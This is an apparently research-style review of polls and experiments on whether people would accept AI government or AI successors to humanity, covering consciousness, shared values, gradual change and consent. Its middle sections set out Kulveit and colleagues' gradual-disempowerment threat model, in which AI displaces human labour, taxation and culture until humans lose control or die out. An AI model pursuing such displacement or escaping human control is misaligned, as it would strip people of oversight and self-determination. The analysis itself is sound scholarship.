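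The university's headline goes further than its survey question. According to The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI*, respondents said whether they supported reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm. Someone who mainly wanted fewer politicians had a reason to say yes, and supporting that change didn't mean giving the algorithm the whole parliament. The published British figures, 31% for and 69% against, add up to 100%, so they don't include a separate share for people who didn't know. If the American figures for and against also add up to 100%, 40% of Americans were in favour.

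Two years earlier, the same university asked about something closer to a real handover. IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reports that a quarter of respondents would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country. Support may have doubled between 2019 and 2021, but the change in the question is a simpler explanation for the difference.

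Support was also high in an autumn 2025 survey of 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39 by the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, and the pollster Rasmussen Reports. The Christian Post reports that 41% supported giving an advanced AI system authority to control public policymaking. Sharyl Attkisson's *41% of young voters say they’d give AI government power* (2025) adds that 35% would let an AI control the world's largest militaries to reduce war casualties, while 56% were opposed. The military question included a benefit but no drawback, which probably raised support.

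The answers vary enormously with the question.

| Survey | What respondents could accept | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|
| CIP, 69 countries | An AI deciding community matters for them, as one of several options | 3.7% |
| Rutgers, US, 2026 | AI making the final call on loans, parole and similar decisions | Under 10% |
| IE University, Europe, 2019 | AI making important decisions about running the country | About 25% |
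| Heartland and Rasmussen, US voters under 40, 2025 | AI controlling public policymaking | 41% |
| IE University, Europe, 2021 | Fewer parliamentarians, with an algorithm taking the seats | 51% |
| IE University, China, 2021 | The same | 75% |

The surveys also differ in country, year and age group, so the table can't show how much of the range is due to wording. Still, it makes sense that support is lowest when people can choose to keep the decision themselves and highest when the alternative is politicians.

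The Chinese figure is harder to explain by wording alone, because Britons answered the same survey and 69% were against. Chinese respondents may trust the technology more, or may feel they have less to lose because they have no competitive national elections to give up. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* also cites a 2020 survey of 142 countries that found a divide between East and West in attitudes to AI decision-making. Results from the United States or Britain are therefore a poor guide to what humanity as a whole would accept.

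### The dispute over Blue Rose's questions

The November poll is the most direct evidence available, so its pollster's methods matter. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* sharply criticizes an earlier Blue Rose Research report, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, which drew on surveys conducted up to March 2026. Neither organization is disinterested. ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a Washington think tank whose donors include technology companies. Blue Rose, the firm of Democratic data analyst David Shor, works for campaign groups. In March 2026, for example, it produced *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* with America Is All In, a climate coalition.

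Some of ITIF's criticisms are fair. The report ends by comparing more than 1,000 videos by how much each raises support for Democrats. Its example script claims that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, which ITIF says has no credible basis. One question made people choose between helping workers who lose their jobs, even if that limits tech companies' profits, and helping tech companies innovate, even if that eliminates jobs. Someone who wanted to help both had no good answer. In response, 58% chose workers, 20% chose companies and 22% were not sure.

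The report contradicts another ITIF complaint, that Blue Rose primed respondents with the idea of a rigged economy and then counted their agreement as confirmation. The question also offered the opposite view, that things in America are mostly fair for everyone, and 26% chose it. Blue Rose asked it in December 2025 and asked the worker question in a separate survey in March 2026.

ITIF also accuses Blue Rose of leading with the 69% who thought smarter-than-human AI would be mostly harmful and burying a balanced result, in which 44% were optimistic about AI's future development and 41% were pessimistic. But both results are on the same slide, under a title that begins "Americans aren't wholly anti-AI", and the opening summary mentions neither. ITIF leaves out the slide's second question on optimism, about AI's long-term impact on society, on which 18% were optimistic, 39% were pessimistic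 and 29% weren't sure.

The fall from 44% to 18% shows how much wording and answer options matter. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports a similar effect across five surveys of randomly recruited Americans. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% took it and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned about AI. All five surveys still found more negative views than positive ones, so the question affects the size of the gap but doesn't seem to affect its direction.

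ITIF's charge of party messaging mostly doesn't apply to the November poll, because none of the reported questions mentions a party or tests an advertisement. Its charge of false choices does apply to the button question. Respondents could only press the button to stop AI from advancing or not press it, and 58% said they would press it. Teslo presents this as support for slowing down, but stopping is more drastic. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, on a poll from September 2026, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Many of the 58% might have chosen to slow AI if the poll had offered that option.

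The demand that humans make *all* major decisions may also obscure intermediate views. Someone who would let an AI manage the electricity grid but not declare war has to decide which answer is closer to their view. Teslo's summary paraphrases the questions, so we can't tell from it whether the original wording was loaded. The best reassurance is that pollsters with different clients and questions have found similar reluctance. Rutgers researchers found even less willingness to let AI make final decisions, in a survey that wasn't designed to help a party or promote a ban.

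ITIF's last objection is that the question about smarter-than-human AI was a "science-fiction hypothetical" and so didn't reflect actual public sentiment. Rejecting hypotheticals would also exclude nearly everything in the November poll. But pollsters can't find out what people think of being governed by superintelligence without asking about something that hasn't happened.

### The accepting minority

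On the earlier Blue Rose questions that offered "not sure" as an answer, between 7% and 29% of respondents chose it. If a similar share were unsure on the November question about living in a world run by superintelligent AI, roughly 12% to 34% would accept such a world.

Answers to related questions fall inside that range. In the earlier Blue Rose report, 17% thought smarter-than-human AI would be mostly beneficial. In the FLI poll, 16% thought superhuman AI should be developed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. The shares are slightly higher for trusting AI with ethical decisions (23%, YouGov) and, among Britons, for being comfortable with smarter AI (26%). These people don't necessarily want AI to rule them, since someone could want superhuman AI soon because they expect it to cure cancer under human direction.

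The share of people who favour AI rule could be smaller than these figures suggest. Blue Rose's earlier surveys used web panels, and the Rutgers sample wasn't random either. Roser leaves out opt-in panels, citing a poll of this kind in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew found 3% when it put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. An error of that size could account for most of a 20% minority in favour of AI rule, but it couldn't turn a 68% majority for human decision-making into a minority.

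Enthusiasts are disproportionately young and male. Among the 16% in the FLI poll, 66% were men, 39% were aged 18 to 34 and 22% worked in tech. In 2021, over 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34 supported putting an algorithm in parliament, while a majority of those over 55 thought it was a bad idea. In the Heartland poll, support for AI control of policymaking reached 54% among people aged 25 to 29.

It also reached 55% among young conservatives, which may reflect current politics more than any settled view of AI. Rutgers asked Americans in late 2024 and again in summer 2026 whether they had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. Confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, while the overall figure barely moved from 46%.

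## Does it matter whether the AI is conscious or shares human values?

Most people in these polls rejected AI rule, but the pollsters told them very little about what the AI would be like. People might accept AI successors more readily if the successors could feel things and cared about what humans care about. This hypothesis is appealing because, if AIs kept holding concerts after humans died out, something people valued would survive only if the AIs could enjoy the music. Daniel Faggella, who coined the term "worthy successor" for an AI valuable enough that humanity should be willing to give way to it, says such an AI must be conscious.

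An AI could have intense experiences without caring about anything humans valued, and one that felt nothing could still run hospitals as humans would have wished. In *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024), Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues describe the hope that machines able to feel and empathise would understand human values better and might therefore be safer. They don't find it convincing, and they recommend against intentionally building conscious AI.

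Researchers have tested parts of the hypothesis by asking whether conscious AI would be dangerous, whether anyone should build it and whether it would be wrong to harm it. In these studies, they did not ask whether people would accept such an AI as humanity's successor.

### Kinder or more dangerous?

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. The researchers had all published at leading AI venues, and 6.2% of those who received the invitation took part. By "subjective experience" the survey meant having a point of view of one's own, from which one perceives things and feels pleasure and pain, so the term covers both consciousness and sentience. Each person judged a random seven of 14 statements, so roughly 385 members of the public and 264 researchers judged each one, giving a margin of error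 of about five or six percentage points.

| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Public: agree / disagree | Researchers: agree / disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should never build it | 41% / 31% | 17% / 59% |
| Developers should actively try to build it | 27% / 46% | 41% / 33% |
| Governments should ban it | 31% / 41% | 15% / 66% |
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without subjective experience | 59% / 14% | 46% / 25% |
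| It would be able to behave more morally towards humanity | 38% / 24% | 31% / 34% |

The public leaned against building such systems but also against banning them. Presumably some people think it would be wrong to build a conscious AI but don't want the government to ban it.

The last two rows matter most for the hypothesis. Dreksler and colleagues also scored the answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), leaving out people who didn't know. The public averaged 0.76 and the researchers 0.29 on whether subjective experience would make AI more dangerous. Both groups averaged close to neutral on whether it would make AI able to behave more morally, at 0.16 for the public and −0.05 for the researchers. Only about a quarter of each group chose the middle answer to that question, but agreement and disagreement among the rest mostly cancelled out.

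This counts against the simple version of the hypothesis, that people welcome an AI more once they learn it can feel. If they expected feelings to make AI kinder, the score for moral behaviour should be well above zero, especially since the statement only said that such an AI would be *able* to behave more morally. Instead, respondents were much surer that feelings would make AI more dangerous. In PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, a podcast interview with Dreksler's co-author Lucius Caviola, co-host Calum Chace says he often asks lay audiences whether the first superintelligence should be conscious or a "zombie" that feels nothing. Almost everybody picks the zombie, he says, because a conscious one makes them think of the Terminator. Like de Garis's shows of hands, this is one speaker's recollection, but it agrees with the survey.

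However, the judgement "dangerous to humanity" bears directly on handover and coexistence, and much less on a future in which humans have already died out peacefully, because the AIs would have no humans left to endanger. Someone could consistently want AI to stay unconscious for as long as people have to live with it, and also think that if machines must replace humanity, it would be better if they could enjoy their existence. The survey can't show how many people hold both views.

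### An assistant that enjoys the breeze

People who say that conscious AI would be more dangerous may be assuming that a machine that can feel would also have plans of its own, and they may fear those plans rather than consciousness itself.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,702 Americans that varied an AI's sentience and autonomy separately. Participants read about Corion, an invented assistant that does calculations and looks things up. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure when a breeze cooled the room and stayed content for a long time afterwards, while the non-sentient one felt nothing. The autonomous Corion turned itself on when the breeze came and decided to read about wind instead of doing sums, while the non-autonomous one stayed off until somebody needed a calculation. All participants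 read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime, then answered questions about AIs in general.

The three experiments that varied sentience disagreed about its effect on fear.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of sentience on seeing AI as harmful | Effect of sentience on support for banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | Increase | Increase |
| 3 | 741 | None | Decrease |
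| 4 | 1,451 | None | None |

The largest experiment found no effect of sentience on fear or support for bans, so the best guess is that sentience alone has little effect on either. Autonomy made people see AI as more harmful in all three experiments that varied it, but never changed their support for bans.

Experiment 2 may have come out differently because it gave participants no information about autonomy. Those who read that Corion had feelings also rated it about 37 points more autonomous, on a 100-point scale, than those who read that it had none. In the later experiments everyone learned whether Corion was autonomous, and sentience stopped making AI seem more harmful. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people automatically think of a feeling machine as a self-governing one. If so, many of the 59% who called conscious AI more dangerous may have been thinking of its independence. (Another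 possible reason for the change is that ChatGPT came out before Experiment 3.)

The method may also have made a difference. Dreksler's respondents had to compare AI with and without experience, which invites people to theorize about how the two would differ. Corion's readers each saw only one version and didn't know what the researchers had changed.

None of this supports the hypothesis much. Autonomy is the feature that most reliably makes people see AI as harmful, and AI successors would be autonomous whether or not they were conscious. Sentience did make people somewhat more willing to treat AIs fairly and with respect. But in the largest experiment, participants who read about a Corion that was both sentient and autonomous didn't show significantly more of this moral concern than those who read about a Corion with only one of the two qualities. Telling people that an autonomous AI also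 has feelings might therefore add little to their moral concern. An overworked assistant is very different from an AI civilisation, though, and people may care more about whether AIs have feelings when the alternative is a planet where nobody feels anything.

### Concern for beings that people don't want to exist

People can oppose creating sentient AI and still believe that sentient AIs deserve respect. In the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute runs with representative samples of American adults, 69% supported a ban on sentient AI and 63% supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI. Yet 71% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and 38% supported legal rights for them. If the same people answered the questions about respect and about banning sentient AI, at least 40% of them must have agreed with both (71 + 69 − 100).

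A person could hold both views in at least two ways. They could want a ban for the AIs' own sake. Fernandez and colleagues warn that if people fail to recognise conscious AIs, they could cause suffering on an unprecedented scale. In *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2025) report that Americans have mixed expectations about how people would treat sentient AIs, including whether they would exploit their labour or be cruel to them. A person could also want a ban for humanity's sake, while accepting that a sentient AI would deserve decent treatment if somebody built one anyway.

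People who support the ban because they fear that humans will torture AIs would have less to fear if AI replaced humanity, while those who fear for humanity may see succession as what the ban should prevent. Dreksler and colleagues say that their data can't separate concern for humans from concern for AIs, and neither can the AIMS percentages.

Some supporters of a ban on sentient AI may not have had a worked-out reason for it. In a 2021 Sentience Institute survey, 58% of Americans supported a global ban on developing sentience in AI, while forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected 24%. Only 35% said that AI could ever be sentient, so at least 23% wanted to ban something they had not said was possible. They may have been sensibly cautious, or they may have had a general dislike of AI that would have led them to support almost any ban on it.

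The AIMS figures are also hard to reconcile with the 31% who wanted a government ban in Dreksler's survey a year later. The answer options probably explain part of the gap, because 28% of Dreksler's public sample chose the middle option or "I don't know". But even if all of them had backed a ban, support would have reached only 59%. "Sentience in robots" may sound more alarming than "subjective experience", and Dreksler's respondents could also endorse milder measures, such as safeguards.

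The samples may differ too. Dreksler and colleagues recruited the public through the online panel Prolific and matched the sample to the population on sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation, but that may not be enough to make it representative. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared a nationally representative sample with a Prolific sample, both from the institute's 2024 AIMS survey. It found substantial differences between them, although the Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex. The Corion experiments also used Prolific, but they are less vulnerable to this problem because they compare randomly assigned groups within one sample.

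*2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions that the institute ran another wave in 2025 but gives no results from it. By 2026 the institute was reporting that people had become more worried about AI and cared less about its welfare. The 38% for legal rights may therefore now be too high, and there is no sign that the public has become more favorable to creating sentient AI.

### Which AIs people would rather not harm

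People are more concerned about some AIs than others. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) ran a conjoint experiment in which they showed 1,163 Americans 13 pairs of artificial beings and asked which of the two it would be more morally wrong to harm. The beings varied on 11 features, and each participant saw seven of those features. The table gives the average change in a being's chance of being chosen when it had a feature "to a great extent" instead of "not at all", except where noted.

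| Feature | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | +24 |
| Expresses emotions | +22 |
| Recognises emotions | +18 |
| Cooperates with humans | +18 |
| Has a human-like body (instead of no body) | +16 |
| Tries to avoid damage | +12 |
| Communicates in human language | +11 |
| Acts autonomously | +11 |
| Runs a complex program | +9 |
| Uses intelligence ("to a great extent" instead of "somewhat") | +8 |
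| Exists for companionship (instead of business, entertainment or experiments) | +8 to +12 |

Every feature increased moral concern for the AI, but the top four all involve treating others well or reading and showing emotion. Ladak and colleagues call these features prosocial. They suggest that people see AI as a threat and so give it the highest moral consideration only if it shows good intentions. The human-like body doesn't fit this pattern. It may have increased concern because people favour whatever looks like a member of their own group, in which case both a successor's appearance and its character could affect people's attitudes towards it.

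The experiment by Ladak and colleagues has less to do with consciousness than the word "emotions" might suggest. They deliberately described only behaviour, because some people think an AI can't feel anything. An AI that "expresses emotions" might have an inner life or might only imitate one. Because the experiment forced a choice, the results show only which AIs people would rather spare.

### From "wrong to harm" to "fit to inherit"

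Believing that it would be terribly wrong to hurt a kind, expressive, human-looking AI doesn't necessarily make someone more willing to see such AIs take humanity's place. Most people also think it would be terribly wrong to hurt a toddler or a dog, but they don't want either to govern them.

Dreksler's respondents made a similar distinction. Asked to assume they were confident that an AI had subjective experience, 55% of the public agreed that people should care for and protect it as they do their pets. Only 33% agreed that it should have the autonomy to act freely and not be under others' control, while 51% disagreed. By contrast, 85% said it should have a responsibility to treat all other beings well. Respondents seem to want a conscious AI to be safe, well behaved and supervised, but humans couldn't supervise an AI successor.

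The features that drew the most concern for an AI also suit a helper better than a successor. An AI cannot cooperate with humans once there are none, and while people are still around, an AI that takes their place may no longer seem cooperative, even if it is polite. If Ladak and colleagues are right that concern depends on good intentions, many people might stop feeling concern for an AI as soon as they saw it as a replacement.

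People may be reluctant to harm an AI even if they don't believe it matters. In the PRISM interview, Caviola describes a game in which Americans could earn an extra five cents by pressing a button to "harm" a chatbot that claimed to be conscious and begged them to stop. Most of them rated its capacity to suffer at or near zero, yet over three rounds they pressed the button only 1.4 times on average. Many explained that they didn't want to be the type of person who would do that. This is a decent motive, but it gives them no reason to want future AIs to replace humanity.

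### Shared values and human origins

The claim about human values has been tested even less than the claim about feelings. None of these experiments varied what an AI values, for example whether it wants human languages and music to survive. "Acts on moral judgments" comes closest, and it had the largest effect in the conjoint experiment, which is mildly encouraging for the hypothesis. But participants weren't told whose morality the AI follows. An AI that judged humans a menace to other animals and acted on that judgment would fit the description, although participants presumably imagined a more benign one.

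A direct test would describe the same painless human extinction to every participant and vary only whether the AI successors can feel and whether they treasure or ignore what humans left behind. Participants would rate how acceptable each outcome was. This would also show whether the successors' values matter more to people than their ability to feel, which questions about harm can't show.

Some evidence bears on continuity with humans, but it concerns what people believe an AI can feel, not what they would accept. Caviola and Ladak asked more than 1,000 Americans to imagine a colleague in 2100 called Emma, who seems warm and a little shy on a video call and turns out to be an AI. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far Emma had real feelings. They also rated ChatGPT at about 10 and an ant at about 45, as Caviola recalls, and humans at close to 100.

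The basic Emma scored only slightly above ChatGPT. Separate groups read versions with more and more reasons to believe in Emma's feelings.

- When all the experts agreed that Emma was conscious, the rating rose but stayed well below the ant's.
- When Emma was also a close friend and an exact digital copy of a human brain, the rating was still slightly below the ant's.
- In the most human version, Emma was a childhood friend whose neurons surgeons had replaced one by one with chips, and who said at each step that nothing felt different. This Emma finally beat the ant, but the rating was still closer to the ant's than to a chimpanzee's or a human's.

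This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that consciousness will make succession acceptable. The last Emma is a case of merging, and is about as continuous with humanity as a machine can be. If the average person doubts that even this Emma has much of an inner life, they will probably doubt it of AIs developed in a data centre. They could agree that conscious successors would be better than unconscious ones and still reject every real candidate as unconscious.

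These are averages, and Caviola stresses that individuals differed enormously. Many participants gave high ratings, and many others stayed near zero whatever they read. Views might also change quickly once people have friends like Emma. Surveys also differ on how sceptical the public is. Caviola says that only about 23% of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible even in principle, but in Dreksler's survey the public's median estimate was a 60% chance that an AI with subjective experience would exist by 2100. Some of that difference probably comes from asking for a number, since people with no idea often pick something near the middle. The middle half of the estimates ran from 24% to 95%.

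Because people's beliefs about AI consciousness vary so widely, a pollster who asks about "conscious AIs" can't assume that every respondent imagines AIs that really feel. Some would imagine a new kind of person, and others a machine that convincingly imitates one.

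## Does it matter whether the change is gradual, painless and agreed to?

People might object less to AI successors if nobody had to die to make room for them, if the change took centuries, or if humanity had agreed to it. The evidence is strongest on whether avoiding deaths makes a difference and weakest on whether agreement does.

### The deaths and the lost future

The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a way to find out whether people care more about the deaths in a catastrophe or about the loss of humanity's future. He compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, and one that kills everyone. The second outcome already includes nearly all the deaths, but humanity loses its future only in the third. Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between the first and second outcomes, but he thought the difference between the second and third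 was greater.

Schubert and colleagues tested this on members of the public in Britain and the United States. They changed "nearly everyone" to 80% of people, so that humanity could plausibly recover. Participants first ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, losing 80% of people, and losing everyone. Those who ranked them in that order (78% to 92% of each group) then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers counted those who chose the second and third as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Each participant read one of five versions, assigned at random.

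| Version | What participants read | UK: extinction uniquely bad | US: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| Animals | It kills 80% or 100% of zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilization | It leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| Salience | The control version, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
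| Utopia | Unless everyone dies, humanity goes on to a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% |

The low figures in the control version don't mean that most people care little about the future. Suppose that the death of everyone alive would be a harm *H* and that the loss of humanity's future would be a further harm *F*. If the harm of the deaths grows in proportion to their number, losing the first 80% of people costs 0.8*H*, and losing the last 20% costs 0.2*H* + *F*. A participant then finds extinction uniquely bad only if

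0.2*H* + *F* > 0.8*H*, or equivalently *F* > 0.6*H*.

Someone who thinks losing the future would be half as bad as eight billion deaths counts among those who don't find extinction uniquely bad, even though they think the lost future is an enormous harm.

The sterilization version is the closest to a peaceful dying out. It removes the killing, which makes *H* smaller but leaves *F* unchanged. In Britain, the share who found extinction uniquely bad doubled, which suggests that roughly a quarter of participants had answered as they did because of the deaths. The American increase was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). In the two samples combined, the share rose from 22% to 39%.

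Even so, most people in both countries thought that the first 80% mattered more, although nobody died in this version. They were presumably thinking of billions of people who wanted children and couldn't have them. So the public's judgement depends heavily on harm to people now alive, including harm other than death. If people *chose* to have no more children, they would avoid much of this other harm too, but the experiment didn't test that case.

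People also seem to object to extinction even when nobody dies early. In the sterilization version, 83% of the British and 92% of the American participants ranked universal sterility as the worst outcome and no catastrophe as the best. That ranking alone doesn't prove they cared about the future, because universal sterility also harms more living people than 80% sterility does. But Coleman and colleagues' participants tended to consider even a painless extinction bad, though less bad than a painful one. Making extinction painless probably removes part of the public's objection but leaves much of it.

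The utopia version had the largest effect, but it is harder to apply to AI successors because it changed two things at once. It described a future without war, crime or depression for survivors, and it added that if everyone died, "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". AI successors could preserve the knowledge and perhaps the culture, so people moved mainly by that loss might object less to extinction with successors, while people moved by the prospect of happy humans might object more, because the successors would replace a wonderful future.

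Acceptance of AI successors may therefore depend on how good people think humanity's future would otherwise be. In a separate American sample of 183 people, those who expected a better future also tended to think extinction would be worse (a correlation of 0.51). If the same pattern holds for succession, people who are pessimistic about humanity's future would most readily accept AI successors.

Schubert and colleagues also tried the control and utopia versions on two unusual groups. Among Oxford students, 37% found extinction uniquely bad in the control version and 77% in the utopia version. Among people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, the figures were 86% and 95%, though these rest on only 28 and 37 answers. In both public samples, people who did better on a test of resisting an intuitive but wrong answer were also more likely to find extinction uniquely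 bad. Perhaps the lost future weighs more with people the longer they think about it, in which case a quick poll would understate the public's considered objection to a painless end. (The article's abstract gives a total of 2,507 participants for the public and student samples, but the samples it describes add up to 2,485.)

### A slow change is not necessarily a gentle one

Kulveit and colleagues argue that in a gradual transition, people would lose the ability to turn back if they disliked where things were going. That ability is one reason a gradual transition sounds kinder than a sudden one. The other is that people would have time to adjust.

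Economies, governments and cultures currently need people, and this gives people influence even when they never vote or protest. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for human labour and consumer spending amounts to about 70% of it, so companies have to employ people and make what people want to buy. Governments need taxpayers, and they rely on soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order. Even a dictator has to worry about a revolt. Ideas need human minds to spread, and a culture that ruins its members tends to die out with them.

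Suppose that AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly everything. Companies that insist on human workers lose out to competitors that use AI. Wages dwindle, people's share of spending shrinks, and businesses have less reason to serve them. Governments collect their taxes from AI profits and staff their police forces with machines. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to oil states, which can ignore their citizens because they don't depend on their taxes. AIs also produce more and more of what people read and watch, and increasingly keep them company.

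Using whichever of these systems still works to fix the others may only move the problem from one system to another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on the state just when it stops depending on them. The companies can also use their growing wealth to lobby governments and influence public opinion. In the milder version of the scenario, people might be richer and safer than they are today but have little say over anything important. In the harsher version, they can no longer afford land or energy, and may eventually die out.

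A gradual transition to AI control doesn't require a malicious AI or a decision to hand over power. A voter could approve of letting AI draft the budget, then negotiate it, then enforce it, and still be horrified by the result. Pollsters who describe a transition as "gradual" leave respondents to guess whether they would keep the power to stop it, and knowing this could easily reverse someone's opinion.

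In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios of this kind show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so the expectation of powerful AI could cause an upheaval before the AI arrives. Kulveit and colleagues have an answer to this. AI surveillance could let a government stop unrest before it starts, and countries and companies that hold back could lose to rivals that don't. That answer is much stronger for the later stages than for the present, when people still have jobs, votes and the ability to strike. The disagreement is largely about whether people will mount effective opposition before they lose the means to do so.

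*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% of Americans held that view. But wanting AI to develop more slowly is different from preferring a slow replacement to a fast one, since many people may want to slow AI down so that there is time to prevent replacement.

### Does the public sense the loss of control?

Teslo thinks most people "sense, instinctively" that they would lose control in this way. The Blue Rose poll can't confirm this, because it measured whether people wanted to end up in an AI-run world, not how they thought it would come about or what they would lose in the process. Respondents who reject such a world may have noticed that their influence depends on their work, or they may like their jobs.

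*What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., is a closer test. The study asked 403 Americans, recruited online in October 2025, to rate 16 possible concerns from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). One concern was that AIs would come to control more and more of society and leave humans with less control over the future, which is a fair description of gradual disempowerment. It ranked seventh, and superintelligence ranked thirteenth. The top three were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, followed by job losses, concentration of power and autonomous weapons.

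The concerns in the middle of the list were rated too closely for their exact order to mean much. Still, a strong and specific instinct about losing control would probably have stood out more. The ratings also tended to rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 0.48 between concerns, so a worried answer about control may partly reflect a general dislike of AI. In Teslo's favour, people were on average at least "somewhat concerned" about losing control, and two of the worries they ranked higher, job losses and concentrated power, are parts of the same process, so they may sense the parts without connecting them.

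Americans seem more afraid that other people will misuse AI than that AI will threaten human survival. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, but Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Fear of misuse is a good reason to distrust AI, but it is different from Teslo's reason.

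Gradual change could also make people more accepting of AI decisions as they got used to them, though early evidence suggests the opposite. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared two waves of a survey, from before and after the boom. In the second wave, far fewer people wanted AI to make decisions with a human who could only step in. Support for this arrangement rose only for hiring, and only slightly, from 17.7% to 20.1%. But a few years of living with chatbots don't tell us much about how people would feel if their grandparents had grown up under AI government. By then, AIs might also be producing much of the culture that shapes people's opinions.

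### Whose agreement would count?

The best-known demand for public consent is Future of Life Institute's October 2025 petition, *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably". At one count, the petition had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories disagree about most other things, as shown by the Transformer headline *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. They selected themselves, so their number doesn't show what share of the public agrees.

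The Statement doesn't specify how to measure buy-in or how strong it would have to be. Buy-in alone also wouldn't be enough to permit AI successors. An AI that had replaced humanity would no longer be under human control, so it would fail the controllability condition even if everyone had voted for it.

The public has not yet agreed to the change. In a poll that Bryson Gillette ran for the Future of Life Institute, only 16% of Americans supported developing superhuman AI under current conditions. Yet 67% expected somebody to develop it, and only 23% thought something would prevent it. If people who expect this outcome do little to resist it, companies could mistake their resignation for consent.

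Populations usually agree to things by majority vote, and people accept losing votes partly because a later majority can reverse the decision. Nobody could reverse the extinction of humanity, and a handover to AI might be almost as permanent. Americans seem to want to keep the ability to stop AI. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. If AI replaced humanity, nobody would be left to use that switch.

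It is also unclear which population should vote. If attitudes to succession varied between countries as much as attitudes to algorithms in parliament do, a worldwide majority could vote to end humanity over the objections of whole countries.

Requiring everyone's consent would protect those countries, but it would amount to a ban, because even if 99.9% of eight billion people agreed, eight million would still refuse. Coexistence is easier to reconcile with dissent, because people who wanted nothing to do with the AIs could perhaps live apart from them, whereas extinction would include them too.

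Suppose instead that no one votes and birth rates fall. If every couple freely chose to have no children, everyone would have consented to their own childlessness but not necessarily to the end of humanity, because each couple might assume that plenty of other people would have children.

Future people raise the hardest problem for consent, because nobody can ask them. If humanity took ten generations to die out, the last generation would live with a decision made centuries before they were born. Once humans were gone, only the AIs could approve of the decision, and they might well be glad to exist. Counting their approval would justify almost any successor that was glad to exist.

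Most polls on AI don't cover these questions, but the large conjoint experiment on AI regulation mentioned earlier, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, varied whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules. Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg ran it in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. The proposals also differed in whether they put people's safety or innovation first and whether regulation was international or national.

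Safety mattered most to respondents, who chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44% of the time. This 12-point gap was about four times as large as the gaps in favour of governments over firms and of international over national rules. People who considered AI's consequences unpredictable preferred safety more strongly.

The countries agreed much more about the goal than about who should pursue it. All seven leaned towards safety, although the Chinese result could have been due to chance (p = 0.072). Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by firms, while respondents in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred governments. Five countries favoured international rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. This is a problem for anyone who hopes for a worldwide vote, because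 the publics of the two leading AI powers were the least interested in making these decisions internationally.

The experiment did not directly measure acceptance of succession. Every proposal would regulate AI in workplaces, policing or war, and none included a referendum or any other form of public consent. Who makes the rules had a small effect, which is a hint that procedure may matter less to people than results. But extending that to the end of humanity would be risky, because being asked could matter much more there than it does for workplace software.

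### An invented experiment with 16 scenarios

A vignette study could measure the effects of pace and consent directly. The following design is invented, as are its results. Every respondent reads that humanity dies out without anyone being killed and that AIs carry on civilisation. Four details vary at random:

- The AIs are conscious, or they feel nothing.
- They treasure human languages, art and science, or they ignore them.
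- Humanity dies out over ten generations, or within one lifetime.
- A large majority in every country voted for the change, or nobody asked them.

If nobody were killed, humanity would take at least about one lifetime to disappear, because even if births stopped tomorrow, today's babies could live another 80 or 100 years.

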